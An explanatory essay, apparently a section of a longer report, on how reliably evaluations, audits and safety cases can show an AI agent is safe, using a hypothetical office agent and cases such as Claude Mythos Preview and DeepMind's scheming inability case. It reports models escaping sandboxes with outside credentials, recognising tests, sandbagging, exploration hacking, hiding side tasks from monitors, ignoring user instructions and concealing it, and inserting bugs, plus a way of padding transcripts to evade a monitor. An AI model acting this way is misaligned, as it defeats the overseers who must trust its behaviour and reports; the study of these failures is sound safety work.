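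Real use can also bring situations that no test contained, even if developers test the whole system, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* recommends. Anthropic reports that early versions of Mythos Preview showed their most worrying behaviour during complex work inside the company, outside the evaluation suite. Developers would probably test the office agent on tidy mailboxes, but a real mailbox might hold ten years of contradictory instructions from three managers.

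### Evaluation awareness

More trials of the same kind don't help against evaluation awareness, because a model that recognises one test can probably recognise the others too.

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), an early experiment by Needham, Edkins and colleagues, asked models whether each of 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets came from an evaluation or from ordinary use. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older Google model, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. People scored 0.92. But a model that can answer this question when asked may not raise it unprompted.

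More recently, Anthropic has measured how often a model's awareness of being tested affects what it does. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews transcripts of automated audits, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings link the model's recognition of a test to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, scored 6 or more. The figures for three earlier models were 36% (Opus 5.5), 35% (Mythos 5.1) and 32% (Opus 5).

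These numbers are hard to use because, as cheema objects, Anthropic says little or nothing about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. A model that notices a test might behave better than usual, or it might behave worse because it thinks nothing is at stake. If the model behaved worse in all of the 43%, the tests would exaggerate the danger.

Anthropic ran its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1. Greater awareness of being tested, at least as Anthropic measures it, probably doesn't explain most of the improvement, because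 Opus 5.5 went outside the sandbox in only 3.3% of scenarios and had almost the same awareness score as Mythos 5.1. The comparison is rough, since the awareness scores come from a different set of tests.

A more direct experiment is to reduce a model's awareness that it is being tested and see what changes. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview by suppressing the internal patterns associated with that awareness. The model became modestly more willing to help with misuse and to follow harmful instructions from whoever had set it up. The effect on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation was limited. This is somewhat reassuring, but Anthropic had no direct evidence that the method would reveal misconduct that appears only when a model thinks the situation is real, and it did not use the method in its most realistic audits.

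Developers can also make the tests harder to recognise. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes such changes to an automated auditing tool. Some audits of Mythos Preview used real software tools and copies of Anthropic's own code. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports Anthropic's August warning that models may still recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe.

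Records of actual use avoid the problem because there is no test to recognise, and Anthropic relies on them more than on anything else. But ordinary work seldom includes the extreme situations in which a model might do the most harm. A trial with the office company's own staff could also give misleading results, because they know how the agent works and would probably give it clearer instructions than the clients' secretaries would.

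### Assessment reliability and Bayes' rule

All these problems lower the assessment reliability, the probability that an evaluation would expose a fault if the system had one. With an estimate of this probability, a reviewer can work out how much a passed test should change her mind.

She also needs the false alarm rate, the probability that a sound system would fail the test. Let *f* be the probability of the fault before the test, *r* the assessment reliability and *a* the false alarm rate. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a system which passed has the fault anyway:

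*f*(1 − *r*) / [*f*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *f*)(1 − *a*)]

The top is the probability that the system is faulty and passes. The bottom is the probability that it passes at all.

For the office agent, *f* is 5%. Suppose the reviewers think the test would catch the fault 80% of the time and would wrongly fail a sound agent 10% of the time. Out of 10,000 agents they knew the same things about, 500 would have the fault and 9,500 would not. Of these, 100 faulty agents and 8,550 sound ones would pass the test, so 1.2% of the 8,650 that passed would be faulty. If the test caught the fault only 30% of the time, 350 faulty agents would pass, and 3.9% of the agents that passed would be faulty.

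149 trials should catch a fault this common at least 95% of the time, but only if the agent behaves in the trials as it does in use. A faulty agent might behave well throughout the test because it recognises the test or because the tasks don't provoke the fault. If the chance of this is about one in six, the reliability drops to 80%, and if it is about two in three, to 30%.

Neither result gets the agent below the company's 1% threshold. A reliability of about 83% would, and so would a reliability of 80% with a starting probability of 4%. The reviewers can't know either figure that precisely, so it would be rash to let the release depend on whether the answer is above or below 1%.

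Passing a second test would help a great deal if the two tests could miss the fault only for unrelated reasons. If the second test were also 80% reliable, the probability of the fault would drop from 1.2% to about 0.3%. But if the agent passed the first test by recognising it, it will probably recognise a second one of the same design, and the second pass adds almost no evidence. Failing a test isn't conclusive either. At 80% reliability, a failure would raise the probability of the fault from 5% to about 30%, so most agents that failed would still be free of it.

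The reliability of an assessment can also vary widely with the fault testers are looking for. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads the work its models do inside the company. The monitor flagged 97% of one set of attempts at a hidden side task. On a harder set of transcripts it flagged 87%, but that fell to 32% when testers placed each transcript between two long stretches of harmless text. It flagged almost nothing against the best strategy a human attacker devised. Quoting any one of these figures as the monitor's reliability would mislead people.

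### Auditing games

Testers can plant faults in a model to estimate how reliably their methods find them. In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden fault, and another team tries to find it without being told what it is. Researchers call the faulty model a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study.

The best-known auditing game appears in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Three of the four auditing teams discovered this. The fourth team, which failed, could only converse with the model and had no access to its weights or training data, as is often the case for outside evaluators.

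AuditBench, which Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues released in 2026, is a much larger collection of such models. Each of its 56 models has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or secret loyalty to a country, and doesn't confess to it when asked. An AI agent audits the models with various sets of tools. Its success varied greatly with how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Behaviours were easier to find when the models had been trained on documents describing them than when they had been trained on examples, and harder to find when the models had been trained more thoroughly not to confess. Some tools found the behaviours well by themselves but helped the agent little when it had to choose how to use them.

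Anthropic's own record is mostly good. In one exercise, an automated auditor found 7 of 10 odd behaviours that researchers had planted through instructions to a model. In another, a person working with such an auditor identified all three models that researchers had trained to undermine Anthropic and flagged neither of the two harmless ones, but the researchers had not trained the three to hide what they were doing. By April 2026 Anthropic had run four exercises on the methods it uses in practice, and it failed the most recent. That model put bugs into code only after working through several sessions with the same memory file, a situation the audit never created.

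The successes can be cited as grounds for optimism about auditing, though the memory file gives sceptics a counterexample. Anthropic treats the miss as consistent with its view that audits may overlook behaviour that is rare both in the audit and in its staff's ordinary use. That is a fair description, but the limitation makes the audit less useful, because companies most need help finding this kind of behaviour. Anthropic adds that its monitoring does detect this model's bad behaviour.

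The numbers are also very small. An auditor who would find only 37% of such models still has a 5% chance of finding three out of three. To claim a reliability of at least 80% with 95% confidence, a team would have to find 14 planted faults in a row. That result would cover only planted faults, and faults that arise by accident in training may be easier or harder to find.

Suppose the office company plants the fault it suspects in ten copies of the agent, and its testers catch it in eight. This is presumably the best evidence the reviewers will have that the test catches the fault 80% of the time. But the true rate could plausibly be as low as 49%, in which case an agent that passes the test still has a 2.9% probability of having the fault. Even 49% is too high if the planted fault shows up in tests and the real one doesn't.

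### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's update on Mythos Preview shows how much can depend on an estimate of reliability. The alignment assessment found no sign of a hidden harmful goal. Anthropic considers three explanations: the model may have no unknown dangerous tendencies, it may have some and have concealed them, or the assessment may not have brought them out often or clearly enough for anyone to notice. Anthropic thinks the first is much more likely than the other two combined, and is moderately confident that the model has no such tendencies.

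The argument that Mythos Preview isn't hiding misalignment is strongest for what Anthropic calls coherent misalignment, where the same harmful aim influences most of what a model does. Such a model would have had to keep its aim secret in every test and throughout its use by Anthropic's staff. Anthropic argues that Mythos Preview is too bad at keeping secrets to do this, so the assessment would probably have caught such an aim.

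Anthropic ran several tests of how well its models keep secrets. In one, SHADE-Arena, a model has to complete a harmful side task during ordinary work without a monitor noticing. Mythos Preview managed this in about 3.8% of cases when it reasoned at length, while earlier models almost never did. In another test, a second AI model tried to extract a password over a long conversation, and no recent Claude model could reliably protect it.

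In a July 2026 analysis, Alexa Pan of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, largely accepts Anthropic's conclusion but questions the evidence that the assessment was reliable. Anthropic's own document partly supports these doubts. The secret-keeping tests put the secret in the model's instructions, which may make it harder to keep than a goal acquired in training. Anthropic can't rule out sandbagging in these tests, and Mythos Preview did worse than the older Opus 4.6 on two of them, which Anthropic calls surprising. Anthropic's reasoning is also somewhat circular. It trusts the alignment assessment because the model did badly at keeping secrets, but a model that was good at keeping secrets might have done badly on purpose.

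Anthropic reasonably replies that a sandbagging model would have had to do slightly better than its predecessors on some tests and slightly worse on others, without ever discussing the plan in its written reasoning. That seems unlikely for a model that can't keep a password secret. The reply is weaker for misalignment that appears only in particular situations, and Anthropic accepts that its audits provide less evidence about that.

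Someone can accept the conclusion and still doubt the assessment's reliability. Suppose, with invented figures, that they already put the chance that Mythos Preview was coherently misaligned at only 1%, and that a sound model would fail the assessment 10% of the time. If the assessment was 80% reliable, passing it lowers the chance to about 0.2%. If it was only 30% reliable, the chance is still low, at about 0.8%, but most of the reassurance comes from the starting figure. Anthropic's reasons for a low starting figure include its experience with earlier models, though it gave that experience less weight than before because Mythos Preview was a bigger step up in ability than previous releases.

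The assessment did find one problem behavior, which closely resembles the suspected fault in the office agent. When Mythos Preview met a technical obstacle, it occasionally ignored the user's instructions in order to get past it. In fewer than 0.0002% of its responses, or one in 500,000, it was dishonest about this or tried to make it harder to notice. But one long task can involve hundreds of responses, and the figure includes only the cases that Anthropic's monitoring picked up.

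Anthropic kept the same general argument in its later reports. In its August 2026 Risk Report, it claimed that its models were unlikely to have strong covert abilities, but listed as a limitation that these abilities might be stronger than it believed. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic acknowledged by November that Mythos 5.2 was better at acting covertly and that this weakened the argument from its alignment assessment. It kept its conclusion, saying that other arguments also supported it. thezvi agrees for now, but worries that a company that only describes changes since its last model could keep repeating an argument after it stops being believable.

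Outsiders may soon be able to check more of this. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would have access similar to an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. That should help with the arguments whose evidence Anthropic can't publish. But it won't stop greater ability from weakening several of the arguments at once. A more capable model is less like earlier models, better at keeping secrets and probably better at recognising tests. Because the arguments can fail together, having several for the same conclusion protects Anthropic less than it would if they could fail only separately.

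## Building the argument from results to acceptability

The reviewers of the office agent now have a claim, a threshold, a clean test record and a rough idea of how reliable the test is. Someone still has to explain why these justify releasing the agent. In other dangerous industries, engineers write this explanation as a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes such arguments as structured and defensible. An argument is defensible only if it is specific enough for a critic to challenge.

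### From nuclear reactors to AI models

Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, in response to a 1957 fire at the Windscale reactor. Other British industries followed after disasters, as Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) recount in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*. Offshore oil and gas companies began writing safety cases after the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. The railways did so after a fire at King's Cross station and a crash at Clapham. Aviation also uses safety cases.

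Regulators once mostly told companies how to design their equipment, and a company that followed the rules had done its duty. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) explain in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s cast doubt on this approach, because the rules did not encourage companies to examine the safety of the whole system. Under the newer approach, the regulator sets a goal and the company argues that it has met it. The system counts as unsafe until the argument is convincing. This approach suits AI, where a detailed rulebook would soon be out of date, but it also has the company with the most to gain from a release write the argument for it.

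A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people responsible for the safety case had largely assumed the aircraft was safe because Nimrods had flown for some thirty years. Someone who starts from an agent's good record and then looks for arguments that it is safe could easily make the same mistake.

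Habli and colleagues acknowledge that no robust evidence shows safety cases work, and that industries adopt them because they seem sensible. Buhl and colleagues add that most practitioners consider them effective. This is weak evidence because practitioners are judging their own work, but better evidence is hard to get when the relevant accidents are so rare.

The idea reached frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, in 2024. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues sorted the arguments a developer could make into four kinds. They also recommended that regulators review a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, alongside the developer's safety case. Later that year, Buhl and her colleagues described what a safety case should contain. They said the developer should write it, someone independent should review it, and a board or regulator should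 use it to make decisions.

A safety case covers one system, while the policies that developers already publish, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, cover all of a company's models. A safety case also has to do more than show that the developer followed its policy. If the policy allows the release of any model below some threshold of ability, Buhl and colleagues want the safety case to explain why models below that threshold are safe enough.

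### The parts of a safety case

A safety case starts with a top claim, which must be about an outcome. In an example from Buhl and colleagues, the top claim is that the system has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. "We tested the agent with the best available methods" can't be the top claim, because it describes what the developer did, not whether the agent is safe.

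The context is the set of conditions under which the claim holds. It covers the system's design and training, who can use it, how they access it, and which safeguards are running.

The writer then breaks the top claim into sub-claims, and those into smaller ones, until each is small enough to support directly with evidence. Besides test results, the evidence can be a mathematical proof, a survey of experts or a study of how an attack might unfold.

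The reasoning that joins these pieces is easy to leave out, because the writer usually finds it obvious. A common notation, called claims, arguments, evidence, requires the writer to state it at every step. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, use three types of step:

- Decomposition splits a claim into several parts. The writer must usually add a side-claim that the parts together are enough.
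- Substitution replaces a claim with one that is easier to support. The side-claim here is that the easier claim keeps what mattered in the original.
- Evidence incorporation explains why a particular piece of evidence supports a particular claim.

Substitution deserves the most suspicion in an AI safety case. The claim "the agent will follow instructions in real offices" is very hard to support, so the company replaces it with "the agent follows instructions in tests that resemble real offices". The test results support the new claim well, but it is easy to forget that the original claim depends on how closely the tests resemble real offices.

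Finally, the developer states the case's assumptions, including how long it remains valid. The example from Buhl and colleagues allows for a year of improvements in prompting and surrounding software, and for some further training. Once the system has improved by more than that, the developer has to write a new case.

Showing by observation alone that a system meets the one-in-ten-million limit would take about 30 million years of use without a disaster, by the earlier formula for clean trials. The example relies instead on the argument that the system isn't capable of causing the disaster at all, which a developer can investigate in weeks. But a developer who is 99% sure that the system lacks the ability still has to account for the remaining 1%, which is a hundred thousand times the limit. Even if the ability would very seldom lead to disaster, the developer has to say so in the case and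 give a reason.

### A tree for the office agent

The company's top claim is the one it wrote before testing. In shortened form, one way to break it down is:

- Version 1.0 is acceptable for release to the client firms for six months.
  - A. The probability that the agent has the suspected fault is below 1%.
    - A1. Before testing, 5% was a fair estimate of that probability.
    - A2. The agent passed the test.
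    - A3. The test would have exposed the fault at least 83% of the time.
  - B. The agent's other failures, such as leaking documents or inventing expenses, are rare and mild enough.
  - C. The monitor checks every run, and the company can switch the agent off everywhere within an hour.
  - D. A 1% risk of the suspected fault is low enough, given who would suffer from it and who would benefit from the release.

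The argument uses Bayes' rule to get from A1, A2 and A3 to A, with a 10% false alarm rate as a stated assumption. It decomposes the top claim into A, B, C and D, so it also needs a side-claim that nothing else important could go wrong.

The evaluation fully supports A2, because A2 only reports the evaluation's result. It can also support part of B, since the company can test for every kind of failure that someone has thought of, but it can't show that the list is complete. To show that, the company would have to study incidents with other agents and ask outsiders, perhaps including a few of the secretaries who will use this agent.

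A3 needs evidence about the test itself. The reviewers' result comes from planted faults, and applying it to a fault that arose by accident treats the two kinds of fault as interchangeable. No further run of the same test could justify this, but knowing how an accidental fault might arise in training would help.

Half of branch C is easy to establish, because the company can switch off every copy one afternoon and time it. The other half is whether someone with the authority to do that will be awake on a Sunday in month five. That depends on the company's staffing, so testing the agent can't answer it.

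An evaluation contributes little to A1 and nothing to D. A1 summarises what the reviewers knew beforehand, such as how often similar agents have had the fault. D is the value judgement behind the ratio of 99 to 1. A company cannot learn from testing the agent whether it is fair to expose a client's customers to a risk they know nothing about.

On the figures so far, the case narrowly fails, because A3 requires 83% and the reviewers' best estimate is 80%. Writing out the tree shows where more work would help. With another month, the company would do better to work on A3 than to run more trials of the same kind, which would strengthen A2, already the strongest claim in the tree.

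B, C and D are also mostly about things other than the language model inside the agent. Habli and colleagues complain that safety cases for frontier AI tend to examine a model's abilities in isolation from any particular deployment. If the office company buys its model from a large developer, that developer may have a safety case about bioweapons and cyberattacks. That safety case would be useful, but it would provide almost no evidence about whether the agent obeys a secretary.

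### Four kinds of argument

Clymer and colleagues distinguish four kinds of argument, which differ in what people must believe about the system to accept them and in when they no longer hold.

In an inability argument, the developer claims that the system can't cause the harm even if it tries. This is attractive because nobody needs to know what the system is trying to do. Buhl and colleagues thought in 2024 that safety cases for the systems of the time could rely on it. In practice, the argument fails somewhat before the system gains the ability, when the developer can no longer rule the ability out. It can't be used for the office agent, because any system that can write a report can also leave something out of it.

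An argument from trustworthiness is that the system could cause the harm but won't. Branch A of the tree is an example. The evidence may come from the system's behaviour, its training or its internal workings. Evidence from behaviour gets weaker as the system's abilities grow, even if it remains trustworthy, because a model that can recognise tests and keep secrets would pass whether or not it was trustworthy.

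Deference means relying on the judgement of a trusted AI adviser. Clymer and colleagues had in mind a future in which AI is much more powerful and people may no longer be able to judge safety arguments themselves. A developer would then argue that the adviser should be believed when it reports that another system is safe. A more capable adviser initially strengthens this argument because it notices more. But the developer must first show that the adviser is honest, which takes an argument from trustworthiness about a very capable system. If the adviser and the system it judges were trained in similar ways, they may share the same faults. The argument also fails once that system can fool the adviser. The adviser's record may not reveal when this happens, because people could check its past answers only on questions they understood.

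A developer can also argue that safeguards around the model will prevent serious harm whatever the model tries to do. This argument works until the model can get past those safeguards.

### Google DeepMind's scheming case

In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025), Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind make an inability argument about scheming, which means covertly pursuing an aim that the developer did not intend. Their top claim is that Gemini 2.5 Pro can't cause severe harm by scheming when the company uses it internally. One worry is that a model might quietly sabotage the AI research or safety work it helps with.

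The argument has two premises:

- To cause severe harm, a scheming model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness.
- The model lacks that level of stealth, or it lacks sufficient situational awareness.

If both premises are true, the conclusion follows. Stealth here means the ability to get around oversight unnoticed. Situational awareness is a system's ability to reason about itself and its surroundings, such as what kind of system it is and how it is running. DeepMind sets the bar for stealth so high, it argues, because ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over their company. An AI system under comparable oversight would presumably need comparable skill to do the same.

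DeepMind can't test a model by having it sabotage Google, so it uses smaller proxy tasks that require the same abilities. Five of them test stealth and eleven test situational awareness. Some of the awareness tasks check whether a model notices that something in its own set-up is restricting it and then removes the restriction. None of the models DeepMind tested showed a worrying level of either ability. DeepMind also released the tasks for others to use.

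A model that fails the tasks today may have a more capable successor in a few months, so the case needs a margin. Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro describes alert thresholds for dangerous abilities, set below the levels the company considers critical. If a model stays below an alert threshold, the company assumes that neither it nor any model developed before the next regular round of tests will reach the critical level. Whether the margin is large enough therefore depends on a forecast of how much models will improve between tests.

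The "or" in the premise about the model's abilities makes the case more robust than it may look, because the premise still holds if we are wrong about only one of them. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 10% chance of being wrong about the model's stealth, a 10% chance of being wrong about its awareness, and a 10% chance that severe harm doesn't require both. If these errors are independent, the argument has about an 11% chance of failing, nearly all of it from the claim about what harm requires.

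But the errors in judging the two abilities may not be independent. A model that deliberately failed the awareness tasks would already have situational awareness and, if nobody noticed, some stealth as well. If the two errors always occur together, the chance of a breakdown rises to 19%. Low scores can't rule out such a model, because it would score low too.

### An external review of the case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) is a detailed critique of DeepMind's argument, published in April 2026 by six outside reviewers. Each reviewer spent about a day a week on the review for three months. They had little contact with DeepMind beyond some clarification of the top claim at the start and comments on a draft near the end.

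The reviewers first read the case separately and noted their concerns, so that they wouldn't influence one another. They then examined its scope and logic, worked out their own account of how a model inside Google could cause severe harm, and judged how strongly the evidence supported each claim. Finally, they wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case does not justify deployment. They set out to show that the system was unsafe, to offset the bias of people defending their own work.

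They praised the case as unusually explicit about its structure and some of its weaknesses. But the most important finding is probably that they could not tell whether the case had informed the decision to release Gemini 2.5 or was only a research exercise.

The uncertainty comes as much from how little Google disclosed as from any flaw in the argument. A safety case is meant to support a particular decision, so a reader who doesn't know what that decision is can't judge whether the case is strong enough.

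The scope was also unclear. DeepMind did not say whether "the model" included tools, long-term memory and other software around it, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It also left "severe harm" undefined, so the reviewers chose their own definition, which includes any single incident that causes losses above $1 billion.

Their most direct objection is that severe harm doesn't require great stealth. Two faulty software releases caused severe harm even though nobody at either company was hiding anything. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out an update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012 a release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

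These examples are not decisive. Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' $1 billion limit. CrowdStrike's is above it, but DeepMind has elsewhere described severe harms as incidents that "significantly harm humanity", and a day of widespread Windows outages may not qualify. Both incidents were also accidents, and DeepMind could reply that it meant deliberate sabotage. The objection still seriously weakens the argument. To cause an outage deliberately, a model might need only to make a change that looked like an honest mistake, which takes much less skill than a long secret campaign. OpenAI's long-running model got out of its sandbox without any stealth, although the harm was slight.

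The reviewers also found that DeepMind offered little support beyond intuition for its comparison with human employees. AI systems work faster than people, many copies can make the same mistake at once, and they can produce more output than people have time to read. An early model might also weaken the company's safety systems, either deliberately or because staff came to rely on it too much, and a later model could exploit that weakness.

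The reviewers asked whether the low test scores would be more likely if DeepMind's claims were true than if they were false. They judged that the scores moderately support the claim that the model did poorly on these kinds of task, but only weakly support the claim that it lacks the abilities that matter in deployment. They declined to give numbers because the tasks overlap and any probabilities would have been very subjective. DeepMind had not ruled out that the model was failing on purpose.

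The reviewers also questioned the margin. Situational awareness and some of the skills behind stealth make a product more useful, so the developer is working to improve abilities whose absence keeps the model safe. The reviewers wanted the case to include a description of the behaviour that would invalidate it if observed.

The reviewers' broadest criticism was that DeepMind argued only from tests of the product. Aviation and nuclear regulators also expect evidence about how an organisation designs, checks and operates its systems. That is the right standard for a case used to justify deployment, though it is demanding for what may have been a research paper. The reviewers accept that the gaps reflect the state of the field.

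### Arguing from training incentives

DeepMind's argument depends on what a model can't do, so it won't last if models keep improving. Buhl and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, sketch a debate-based argument meant to last longer. It concerns an agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage the work, for example by producing false results. The agent is capable of sabotage, but the argument is that its training would make it too honest to commit sabotage often enough to matter. The argument is hypothetical, one that a developer could make if certain research succeeded.

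In debate training, two AI systems argue over the answer to a question, a judge (a human or a model that imitates one) picks the winner, and training rewards the systems accordingly. The full argument may be far too long for anyone to read, so the debaters narrow it to one disputed point at a time until the remaining point is simple enough to judge. Debate is meant to make lying a losing strategy, because an equally capable opponent will steer the debate towards the lie.

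The safety case then rests on four claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as possible, so that neither debater could do much better by changing its strategy.
2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training during deployment keeps the error rate below a slightly higher limit, called ε.
4. With an error rate of ε, the agent can't cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

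None of the four claims is fully established, and the claim that training has succeeded has perhaps the largest gap. A model might avoid trying certain winning moves so that training never reinforces them, which researchers call exploration hacking. For instance, it might never use a good counterargument that it didn't want people to know about. Buhl and colleagues have several ideas for detecting this, but they say nobody yet knows how to rule it out. Exploration hacking resembles deliberately failing a test, so the sketch partly moves that worry from evaluation to training.

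The claim that good play leads to correct answers depends on a debate format in which a dishonest debater can't win with an argument whose flaw is too hard for either side to find. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed one in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). Their proof requires a stability assumption, roughly that small errors in the probabilities given to individual points don't change the final answer. It is unknown whether real research questions satisfy this assumption. Human judges may also have systematic biases, and some true claims, such as a good researcher's hunch about which experiment to run, may be hard to defend step by step.

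If a model imitates the human judge, the developer must also show that it isn't deliberately misrepresenting human judgement. The sketch suggests doing this by testing whether the model can deceive, so part of the new case is an inability argument much like DeepMind's.

The claim about continued training is simpler. Debates check every answer or action, and the developer retrains the agent at regular intervals. The developer would still have to show that it had set this up properly, and a few mistakes between updates must be tolerable.

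In the sketch, the agent works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, in a datacentre with no outside connection. The developer takes out something like a research paper, has a separate process check it, and resets the datacentre. The developer then uses this setting to argue that serious sabotage would take more bad actions than the agent's error rate allows.

A low average error rate may not be enough for this. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a run involves 10,000 actions, ε is 0.1%, and sabotage takes 50 bad actions. The agent makes ten errors per run on average. If errors occur independently, the chance of 50 in one run is less than one in a billion billion. But an agent that behaved perfectly in four runs out of five and took 50 bad actions in the fifth would have the same average. It could do this without remembering earlier runs, by choosing at random which runs to sabotage.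 Buhl and colleagues propose a calculation that uses a probability distribution for the error rate. This could account for such clustering, but the developer would need evidence that errors don't cluster in this way.

According to the sketch, nobody can make a strong argument of this kind with current techniques. Such an argument also would not transfer easily to the office agent, which works in live mailboxes, where a single email can do lasting harm.

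### OpenAI's guidance on training

On 29 September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model tries things and gets rewards for success. The Indian Express quotes the company calling safety cases "an aspirational north star we are building towards". OpenAI acknowledged that it would be hard to make safety cases as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings complex behaviour that earlier models lacked.

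The guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. For example, OpenAI recommends that developers penalise models for exploiting flaws in their training tasks, keep unalterable records of agents' actions, and run a live monitor that can pause training automatically. It also recommends tracking whether models recognise tests and setting levels at which the developer must stop. According to thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the guidelines also call for written dissents before a run begins and for approval from the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist.

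thezvi thinks that following all of this would be a great improvement, but that it wouldn't amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He seems to be right, and for a fairly simple reason. A list of good practices describes what the developer does, whereas a safety case has to argue that the result is safe enough. The practices could supply much of the evidence for such an argument, but someone would still have to write it.

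The guidelines also cover only training, not the use of a finished model by OpenAI or its customers. An argument that a model is safe to train may not help much with deployment, because the two rely on different protections. In November OpenAI said that during research it depends heavily on sandboxes and security, since it can't yet fully rely on a model's alignment to prevent harm. Once the model has wider access, its alignment and the controls on the whole system matter more. A developer with an excellent case for training a model in a sealed datacentre could therefore have almost no case for giving it access to a client's email.

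## Looking for doubts and stating confidence

The office company's argument fails because the reviewers' estimate of the test's reliability is slightly too low to support a release. People who have spent weeks on an argument this close to succeeding will be tempted to find a reason to raise the estimate, and they may do so in good faith. They know every step that supports a release because they looked for those steps, but nobody has looked nearly as hard for what is missing.

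### The Nimrod safety case

The RAF Nimrod that burned over Afghanistan in 2006 had a safety case. Fuel had leaked onto a pipe at about 400 degrees, in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach. The inquiry's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, concludes that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss. BAE Systems wrote the first two phases of the safety case, and a Ministry of Defence team wrote the third. Another company, QinetiQ, was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*.

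*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), a speech to nuclear engineers, describes how little scrutiny the Nimrod safety case got. Nobody at the aircraft's home base helped to write it, and very few people there knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session, although it left 40% of the risks open or badly controlled, including the one that killed the crew. The officials probably needed no new evidence to see that something was wrong, and they could have refused to sign until somebody had dealt with the open items.

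Haddon-Cave found similar faults in other military safety cases. The people who wrote them argued that an aircraft was safe without asking what might make it unsafe, and he calls the results self-fulfilling prophecies. He also distrusts the diagrams, some of them yards long, that engineers use to display their arguments, because people find complexity comforting. He recommends a list of traps by the safety engineer Tim Kelly. One is the "apologetic safety case", where the author admits that something doesn't work as intended and then explains why that is fine. The office company would fall into this trap if it wrote that its testers missed two of the ten planted faults but that those two were unusually subtle.

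Haddon-Cave nevertheless considers safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. He wanted them to be short, written inside the organisation, and informed by the people who operate the equipment. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", so that writers would think about managing risks instead of assuming safety. Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence reviewed and rejected risk cases. A new name would have been a weak remedy anyway, and asking two secretaries from a client firm to read the office agent's case would probably do more good.

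### Leveson's criticism and the replies

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the safety case method itself is flawed. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) defines a safety case as an argument for why a system is safe, and she mainly objects to that aim. Someone who sets out to show that a system is safe will notice and trust the evidence that it is, a tendency psychologists call confirmation bias.

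In a 2014 mailing-list discussion, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, Leveson added that reviewers have the same bias as authors, and that most of the published safety cases she had seen were incorrect. She thinks regulators do better to prescribe specific measures based on historical precedent. She also doubts that regulators can have all the expertise needed to judge a new argument for every system.

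Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist at Bielefeld University, asked in the same discussion why the bias doesn't ruin civil aviation, where engineers who often work for the manufacturer approve designs on the regulator's behalf. Leveson could answer that those engineers check designs against detailed rules, which leave less room for a persuasive story.

Her paper also claimed that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* calls this a "bold statement". The claim doesn't seem to prove much, because drilling for oil at sea is dangerous under any regulator, and Britain's offshore industry adopted safety cases in response to a disaster.

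Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who defend safety cases, accept that the criticism about confirmation bias is credible. They reject some other criticisms as resting on false premises, such as the idea that engineers only ever write safety cases at the end of development. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports research suggesting that a safety case free of the bias is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce. One response comes from Hawkins, whose *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) takes up Leveson's criticisms and offers a method in which the author must also ask why the system may be unsafe.

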